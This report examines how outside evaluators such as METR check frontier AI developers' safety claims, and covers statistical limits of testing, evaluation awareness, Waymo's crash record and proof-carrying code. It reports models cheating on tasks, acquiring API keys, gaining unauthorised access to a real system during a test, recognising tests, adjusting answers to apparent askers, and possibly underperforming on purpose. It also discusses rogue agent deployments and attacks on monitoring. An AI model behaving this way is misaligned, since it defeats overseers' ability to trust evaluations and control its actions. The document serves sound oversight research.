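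METR doubted that the tests were sensitive enough. It expected Opus 4.6 to recognise artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic's assessment had also missed some of the several known examples of bad behaviour. On METR's own tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, although METR warned that it had not checked the two models in the same way. Anthropic also told METR privately that the model tended to acquire API keys, which work like the stray tokens in the coding-agent case. The source of this tendency was unclear.

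METR also objected to the evidence that Opus 4.6 had limited abilities, which came mainly from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. In the final results, none of them believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But METR pointed out that three had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misread the question or felt pressured, and METR could not tell which without a fuller description of the follow-up.

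Anthropic's private answers settled some of METR's objections but raised new doubts. Anthropic disclosed that an experiment measuring how well the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This left METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

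METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. A verifier deciding whether to allow the model's release would not have had this evidence.

Evidence of this kind also depends on someone noticing the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January, during a cybersecurity test. The model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed this one. Its staff found the transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further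 incidents of similar severity.

The January incident happened in a test, so it does not contradict what METR wrote about public use. But METR assessed the model in March without knowing about the incident, because Anthropic did not know about it either. In October 2025, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents, and to share them with reviewers, if it wanted to use a lack of incidents as evidence.

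Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of METR's review, and the changes removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions and recommends the review of the original, which shows what Anthropic had considered good enough before METR objected.

### May 2026: a conclusion that the evidence did not establish

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered several dangers. In May, METR reviewed the section on automated research, which argued that neither Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Anthropic model posed more than a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

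Anthropic again relied on a staff survey for its argument. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the level of risk because there were few respondents and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. When one respondent left a question blank, Anthropic counted it as a "no". The argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI might speed up AI research substantially, and so contribute to the danger, well before it could do all of the work.

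METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, updated to account for Anthropic's planned changes to the section, still found the support inadequate.

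METR therefore thought that the model was safe in this respect but that the developer had not shown it. The first judgment is enough for a customer who only wants to know whether Opus 4.6 is dangerous. But a verifier who accepts the safety case also accepts its method, which the developer will probably use again. A small survey with a coarse question might produce the same reassuring result for a model that could automate research. A rule of accepting such evidence is unsound even if the first claim accepted under it is true, so a regulator could reasonably believe that a system is safe and still send the case back.

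In June, METR (2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, before its release. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on limited information from Anthropic, and said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer. A reviewer whose own tests no longer set a limit depends more on the developer's evidence, which METR had found inadequate a month earlier.

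### Four companies and a silent exit

Also in May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and did not start from a developer's safety case. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored its agents.

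METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. Such an attack can reveal weaknesses that the developer does not know about and so could not disclose in documents or interviews.

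None of the companies had the right to approve the final report. But each could withdraw from the study without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information, so outsiders cannot tell whether an absent company withdrew or was never approached. METR disclosed this arrangement and said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

METR also acknowledged that needing good relations with the companies affected its review. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its assessment, but it stood by its conclusions. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

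### October 2026: a review from the report alone

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covered the period up to 15 July. It raised the company's estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes. Its misalignment argument had eight main claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that Anthropic had considered a sufficient range of threats.

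Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

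A reviewer who has only the document can find a missing premise or an overconfident inference, but is much less likely to find an error in how the developer collected its evidence. The corrected answer about training pressure and the faults in the side-task experiment both emerged in METR's exchanges with Anthropic, and someone who read only the reports would probably have missed them.

### November 2026: eleven weeks of high access

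METR had far more information when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The work occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and included about 15 interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. However, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

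Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. One important measure was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

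METR gave little weight to how productive employees felt. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa notes that an experiment may now take an afternoon to set up but still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful.

METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied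 an acceleration factor of 1.97.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the admission that the guess might be wrong in the direction that mattered. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the public version. According to Chan and Huamani, METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, when the models were almost four months old.

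### What Anthropic redacted, and why

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and could say where its findings depended on redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

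Redactions had mattered much less in earlier reviews. The table below gives METR's own account of them.

| Review | Company's control over METR's text | What redactions affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Checked it before publication, made no changes | Two details in Anthropic's report that mattered to METR's assessment, about computing power and about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 |
| March 2026 | Could redact or veto | Nothing with a large influence on METR's conclusions |
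| Four companies, May 2026 | Could redact private information or withdraw, but not veto the report | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report says so |
| October 2026 | Could redact or veto | Nothing, because Anthropic made no redactions |
| Research speed-up, November 2026 | Could redact private information | Most of the most informative evidence |

In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said that it removed text that would make misuse easier, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed any public benefit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) repeats these reasons and proposes that, because the company cannot publish everything, it give outside evaluators deep access and have them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Under this policy, six METR employees received company equipment and workspace in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR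 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. However, it cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

METR examined the redactions in the first two reports and thought they were reasonable overall. It also checked the labels giving the reasons for the redactions. In March, it agreed that four of the five redacted passages were commercially sensitive and suggested a more accurate label for the fifth, which Anthropic had removed for "public safety reasons".

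Anthropic said that the November redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

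The reason for not publishing is serious, because if AI research is speeding up dangerously, explaining how to speed it up further would make matters worse. But the argument gets stronger as the finding gets more alarming, so the public may see the least evidence when it has the most cause to want it. Like other arguments against publishing, it is much weaker as grounds for withholding evidence from a regulator bound to secrecy.

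### Relying on a verdict without its grounds

A reader of the November assessment knows that a group of specialists saw the private evidence and reached a conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that a stronger case exists than the one it was free to publish. A developer makes the same kind of claim when it says it has a confidential safety argument. METR's claim deserves more weight because METR has read the material, did not produce it and does not sell the models, but the reader still cannot check the unpublished case for mistakes.

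A reviewer's verdict, like a developer's word, is strong evidence only if the reviewer would rarely give it when it was false. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent confident that a system is safe, and a reviewer would approve 95 per cent of safe systems. If the reviewer would also approve 30 per cent of unsafe systems, its approval raises the reader's confidence to about 97 per cent. If it would approve only 5 per cent of them, confidence rises to about 99.4 per cent. Readers can try to judge which figure is closer to the truth if they can see the reviewer's reasons, but otherwise they have to rely on the reviewer's record.

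METR's record is too short to show whether it would recognise a high risk. In October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and those verdicts may all have been right. Its published objections are better evidence of its care, especially in the May review, which rejected Anthropic's evidence but accepted its conclusion. Readers could judge those objections because the survey and its faults were public.

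A reviewer's finding is also more believable when it is unwelcome to the company that controls the reviewer's access. METR's statement that the public report understated the acceleration meets this condition. The estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast is harder to classify. It is bad news for anyone worried about losing control of AI, but Chan and Huamani note that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may welcome faster progress.

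Someone who used only the published benchmark analysis could defend an estimate as low as 1.4, or even 1.1. METR's figure of about two also reflects evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. A reader who trusts METR should generally prefer its figure, because Anthropic chose which evidence to remove and what remains may not be representative. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The METR team did not fully agree. Another competent group might reach a different number from the same evidence. Two careful readers of the same air-traffic safety case, for example, marked mostly different faults.

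A second group of reviewers would therefore be more useful to the public than a longer statement from METR, provided it saw the same private material and wrote down its conclusions before reading METR's. Governments could also examine the material themselves. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the writer Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress could decide what to ask for by using the table in which METR lists what it could not discuss.

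## What test results and operating experience can establish

METR was more confident about Claude Opus 4.6 because the public had already used it for weeks without a major incident. How much a clean record can show depends mainly on how many chances the system had to fail. A verifier can calculate precisely how much the record shows if it meets certain conditions, but records for frontier models fail to meet most of them.

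### The 3/n bound

Suppose a coding agent misuses a stray token with probability p on each task, independently of the other tasks. The probability that it completes n tasks without misuse is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls as p rises, so the verifier can find the value of p at which a log of n tasks would have only a 5 per cent chance of showing no misuse.

1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides. This gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
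3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3.
4. Therefore p is about 3/n.

After n clean tests, the verifier can have 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The developer's log of 1,000 staging tasks thus supports a rate below 3 in 1,000. Lower rates need proportionally more tests:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time at 1,000 tests a day |
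|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 8,000 years |

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 95 per cent confidence in a bound means that if the true rate were above it, a clean record would have at most a 5 per cent chance of occurring. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what the verifier believed beforehand, so it may not be 95 per cent.

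A rule that accepts the claim "below 1 in 1,000" only after 3,000 clean tests therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting it when it is false. But the rule also rejects many agents for which the claim is true. An agent that fails once in 2,000 tasks fails half as often as the claim allows, yet has only a 22 per cent chance of passing. To pass 95 per cent of the time, an agent would have to fail almost 60 times less often than the claim allows. The verifier can allow one failure, but then the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tasks, and the trial needs 4,700 tasks. Either way, the 5 per cent figure assumes that the developer runs the trial only once.

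Even a low failure rate may mean many failures. If customers' agents come across stray tokens in 100,000 tasks a day, a misuse rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100 misused tokens a day.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Aviation engineers ran into this limit decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years.

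Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. On average, a single copy would run for about 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years, and a statistically satisfactory test would need more than one. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit for an AI catastrophe is one in ten million a year. By the 3/n bound, showing from experience alone that a system meets this limit would take 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe.

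According to Littlewood and Strigini, if an observer starts with no useful knowledge about a system and sees it run for t hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). The observer should therefore give the system only an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. The same formula works for tasks. A coding agent that has completed 3,000 tasks without failure has a 50 per cent chance of completing the next 3,000 without failure, and a 0.3 per cent chance of completing the next million.

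Developers have tried to get around the limit by testing a program, fixing each fault that appears, and extrapolating the improvement. But the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and achieves less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for another program and found that 23 bugs would have to be fixed before it met an aviation-style target, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule this out only if the repaired program runs for a long time.

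Redundancy can make failures rarer, but how much rarer depends on whether the redundant systems fail independently. If three separately written programs vote on every output, and each gives a wrong answer on one input in a million, the majority should be wrong on only about three inputs in a trillion, assuming independent failures. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot justify assuming independence, because confirming that the versions almost never fail together takes as long as testing one extremely reliable system. The same objection applies to a developer who has a second AI model watch the coding agent and then multiplies the two failure rates, especially if the two models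 had similar training.

A good track record with earlier products also helps less than a verifier might hope. If a developer's method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the verifier had no prior view of its reliability, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight safe models in a row would justify only 90 per cent confidence that the ninth is safe, provided that it resembles the others.

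Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that its software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which a safety assessment could never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to have separate safety mechanisms. About 30,000 tests without a failure could support a rate of one in 10,000, and running that many is feasible for many systems. For the coding agent, the separate mechanism could be the hosting provider's rule that a named employee must confirm every deletion.

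### Conservative Bayesian inference

A verifier usually has evidence before testing starts, such as a review of the design. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify that much detail, and when a test produces few or no failures, the invented details can determine the answer.

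Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. The verifier might say only "I am 90 per cent confident that the system meets its target". Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leaves the verifier least confident after the tests.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company wants to show that its car is at least as safe, and its engineers aimed for a car 100 times safer. In the worst case, a car that meets the target only just meets it, and a car that misses it is only slightly more dangerous than a human driver, which makes the bad car hard to detect. Let h be the human rate, g the engineers' target and n the number of miles without a fatality. Bayes' rule then gives approximately:

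final odds = starting odds × e^(n(h − g))

A verifier who wants 95 per cent confidence needs final odds of 19 to 1. Starting with 90 per cent confidence means starting with odds of 9 to 1, so the miles need to improve the odds by a factor of only 2.1. The table gives Zhao and colleagues' results for strong and weak starting confidence, and the middle row is calculated from the same formula.

| Starting confidence that the car meets its target | Factor the miles must supply | Fatality-free miles needed |
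|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 69 million |
| 50% | 19 | 273 million |
| 10% | 171 | 476 million |

The 3/n bound gives 275 million miles, almost the same as the middle row. Strong earlier evidence can cut the necessary testing by three-quarters, but a developer who persuades the verifier to start at 90 per cent instead of 10 avoids about 400 million miles of testing. The verifier should therefore set the starting figure itself and ask what supports it. For a car, Zhao and colleagues suggest that part of the support could come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the vehicle and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A frontier model contains no such subsystem, although the software around it may.

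The method also can't support a claim stronger than the engineers' target, however many miles the car drives without incident. Developers still have to put the system into use before the evidence is complete. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how a company can limit the danger by deploying cars in stages, with each stage of safe operation justifying a slightly stronger prediction about the next.

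### Four assumptions that frontier models break

The 3/n bound relies on four assumptions:

- The tests are a random sample of real use.
- The result of one test does not depend on the results of others.
- The system stays the same between testing and use.
- The system behaves the same way in a test as it does in use.

A developer cannot sample a frontier model's real use before release, because customers have not yet come up with most of its uses. Littlewood and Strigini note that even ordinary software can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability at one site from its reliability at the other. A failure rate measured on ordinary tasks also does not limit how often an attacker can make the model fail. If one prompt in a billion defeats the model's safeguards, ordinary users will hardly ever type it, but an attacker who finds it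 can use it every time.

Tests of a language model are rarely independent either. Suppose the developer of the coding agent wrote 100 staging tasks and made ten slightly different versions of each. If the agent behaves the same way in all ten versions, the log contains only 100 independent results, and the bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to such cases by treating the chance of a failure immediately after another failure as a separate unknown. The verifier then needs to judge how strongly the tests depend on one another, which requires seeing how the developer wrote them.

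Developers also retrain frontier models, rewrite their instructions and connect them to new tools. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that test results support a reliability claim only for the version tested. (Whether the developer tested the version it claims to have tested is a separate problem, which calls for cryptographic evidence.) Zhao and colleagues calculated how much new testing a change requires. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million clean miles that a confident verifier requires, and the company then updates its software. If the verifier is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. At 99 per cent certainty, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles. At 80 per cent, it needs about 170 million, far more than the original, because miles driven by the old version can't reduce the doubt that the new one is worse.

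### Evaluation awareness

For a frontier model, the hardest assumption to defend may be that it will behave the same in use as it did in testing, because such models can often tell when someone is testing them. This assumption is rarely an issue for a bridge or a valve.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the interaction served a real need or an assessment. Each record's score was its share of "test" answers. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use, counting ties as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

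The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. In each of the three closed-source families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues also summarise earlier measurements. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine frontier models and found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, the kind the coding agent performs. Anthropic reported in the same year that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training, though a model may also notice a test without remarking on it.

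These scores probably overstate what models notice unprompted, since the researchers asked the models directly. They could also be too low, because the method assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Above all, they measure whether a model can recognise a test, not whether it then behaves differently.

There is some evidence that models adjust their answers to who appears to be asking. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks from different apparent users. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones did not, which makes the adjustment harder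 to detect.

A small average effect is not very reassuring when the verifier cares about rare failures. Suppose the coding agent recognises 90 per cent of the tasks with planted tokens as tests, and always behaves well in those. Then only about 100 of its 1,000 clean tasks are evidence of how it behaves with customers, and the bound rises from 0.3 to 3 per cent. If it recognises every such task, the tests provide no bound.

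Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling real interactions does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right. Records of real use mostly avoid the problem of a model recognizing that it is being tested, but they exist only after customers have faced the risk.

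Models can also underperform on purpose without revealing it. And a model may contain hidden behaviour that no efficient test would find.

### How hard the testers tried

Many safety cases for frontier models argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability. That claim needs a different kind of evidence than a failure rate. If a model fails 3,000 times to write a working cyberattack, the 3/n bound applies only to its success rate with those prompts and tools, and someone with a better prompt might succeed on the first attempt.

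When Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model, instead of using one fixed set for all, the measured ability rose by up to 0.08. The scores of three successive OpenAI models rose by only 0.05 in total, from 0.78 to 0.83. The effort testers put into choosing questions could therefore affect a score more than two generations of progress. Some prompts that worked well for one model did little better than chance with another, so giving every model the same test is not necessarily fair.

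A verifier should ask the developer what it tried in order to raise the scores, and whether they were still rising when it stopped. Li and colleagues found that scores from their own method levelled off after about five to seven questions. That is reasonable evidence that more effort of the same kind would have added little, though it can't rule out that a new technique would raise the scores further.

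### Waymo's operating record

This kind of evidence works better for self-driving cars, because a crash is hard to overlook and a car on a public road is in real use whether or not anyone is studying it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs a learned system with a published safety case, an outside audit and a very large operating record.

By September 2026, Waymo was reporting on 271 million miles without a human driver. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's calculation that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) gives the reduction as 82%. Together, the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. A count of 185 might plausibly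 vary by 25 or 30 in either direction by chance, which is far too little to explain the gap.

The remaining doubt is about the comparison with human drivers, because Waymo produced the estimate for them itself. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, also warns that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than those for human drivers. The study Hughes discusses came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The two percentages measure different things, but the independent study also found a large reduction.

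The record is much weaker evidence about deaths than about injuries. Even if no one had died in any crash over those 271 million miles, the 3/n bound would be about 1.1 fatal events per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate that Zhao and colleagues used. The record could therefore barely show that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. It also combines different cities and several years of changing software.

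In 2026 the cars repeatedly failed in a situation that these averages don't show. In April and May, some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and in June recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo later resumed the rides. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame, California, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic.

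California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the department saw "an imminent hazard to public safety" and a pattern that earlier corrections had not fixed. Waymo then stopped all freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

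Two more recalls followed, each apparently covering the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026) explains in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one dealt with closed freeway lanes and the other with cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. At the end of November, one of the two problems still had no final fix.

The freeway ban is consistent with the injury figures. A few incursions hardly affect an average over 271 million miles, so a car can be much safer than a human driver overall and still be dangerous near road workers. A verifier can therefore accept the claim about average injuries without accepting that the cars are safe in construction zones. The department's order reflects this distinction, since it restricted freeway driving but still let the cars carry passengers on city streets.

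Waymo's recall documents list 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. This is weak evidence that such incidents are safe. If they were independent, 11 without an injury are consistent with a chance of injury as high as 24 per cent per incident. The department was right to act before anyone was hurt.

The November recall for closed lanes also shows that a repair proves little by itself. After June, Waymo had new software and claimed that it worked, but the earlier miles were not evidence for the part that had changed. Before freeways reopen, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has not published a numerical standard. If it asked for 95 per cent confidence that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters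 with closures in which the car never entered one, and miles on open freeway would not count. Waymo could collect those encounters with trained specialists behind the wheel.

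## Proof-carrying code and other checkable certificates

A program that passes all its tests may still fail on an input nobody tried. A mathematical proof can cover every input, but the developer usually supplies the proof, and a verifier reading a long one may miss a mistake. Computer scientists therefore write proofs that a simple program can check. Such a proof is a certificate, an object that accompanies a claim and lets a checker confirm the claim without trusting whoever made it.

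### How proof-carrying code works

The core of an operating system, called the kernel, has access to all of the computer's memory. Some applications would run faster if they could install a little of their own code in the kernel, but faulty or malicious code there could corrupt the whole machine. The kernel could monitor the code as it runs, but that would slow the code down. It could also require a digital signature, but a signature shows only who supplied the code, not whether it is safe.

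Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed proof-carrying code instead. It works in four steps:

1. The host, in this case the kernel, publishes a safety policy. This defines what each instruction needs in order to be safe, what the code may assume when it starts, and which rules of logic a proof may use.
2. The supplier proves that its code obeys the policy, and sends the code and the proof together.
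3. The host goes through the code it has received and derives a logical formula, the verification condition. If the condition is true, the code cannot break the policy.
4. A small checker confirms that the supplier's proof is a valid proof of this condition. The host can then run the code as often as it likes without supervising it.

Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that the supplier derives the condition in order to prove it, and the host also derives it in order to know what the proof must establish. If the host let the supplier state the condition, the supplier could prove something true but irrelevant.

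In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag followed by an item of data. A user's code may read both parts of its own entry, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The code adds 1 to the data if it has permission. The tag is at address *a* and the data is at *a* + 8.

| Instruction | What it needs in order to be safe |
|---|---|
| 1. Calculate the address of the data, *a* + 8. | Nothing |
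| 2. Read the data. | *a* + 8 is readable. |
| 3. Read the tag, at address (*a* + 8) − 8. | (*a* + 8) − 8 is readable. |
| 4. Add 1 to the copy of the data. | Nothing |
| 5. If the tag is zero, skip to instruction 7. | Nothing |
| 6. Write the new value over the old data. | *a* + 8 is writable. |
| 7. Stop. | Nothing |

The verification condition combines these needs. It requires that *a* + 8 and (*a* + 8) − 8 be readable, and that *a* + 8 be writable if the tag is not zero, because the program reaches instruction 6 only in that case. The policy already lets the code assume that *a* and *a* + 8 are readable and that *a* + 8 is writable if the tag is not zero, so the main step in the proof is to show that (*a* + 8) − 8 equals *a*. This step needs a special rule because 64-bit numbers wrap around to zero when they get too large. The checker validated the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

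Programs with loops are harder because the supplier has to state an invariant, a fact that is true at the start of each pass through the loop. Necula and Lee had to write theirs by hand. The host does not have to trust the invariant, because the verification condition requires a proof that it is true before the first pass and that each pass keeps it true.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested their method on packet filters, short programs that inspect each packet arriving from a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also allowed jumps only to later instructions, which guaranteed that the filter would finish. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language, a readable form of machine code.

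| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size of code and proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| Internet packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| Packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| Packets for one numbered port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The kernel checked each proof only once, so the filters then ran about ten times as fast as filters under the standard method, which checked every operation as it happened. After 1,200 packets, the last filter in the table had saved as much time as the kernel spent checking its proof. That is little more than a second of traffic on the university network that Necula and Lee measured.

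### Tampering with the code or the proof

An attacker might alter the package on its way to the host. The checker rejects a damaged proof. If the attacker alters the code, the host derives the condition from the altered code, and the old proof usually no longer matches. Suppose the attacker removes instruction 5 from the table program, so that the program changes the data even when the tag is zero. The host would then require a proof that *a* + 8 is always writable. The policy does not grant this, so no valid proof exists.

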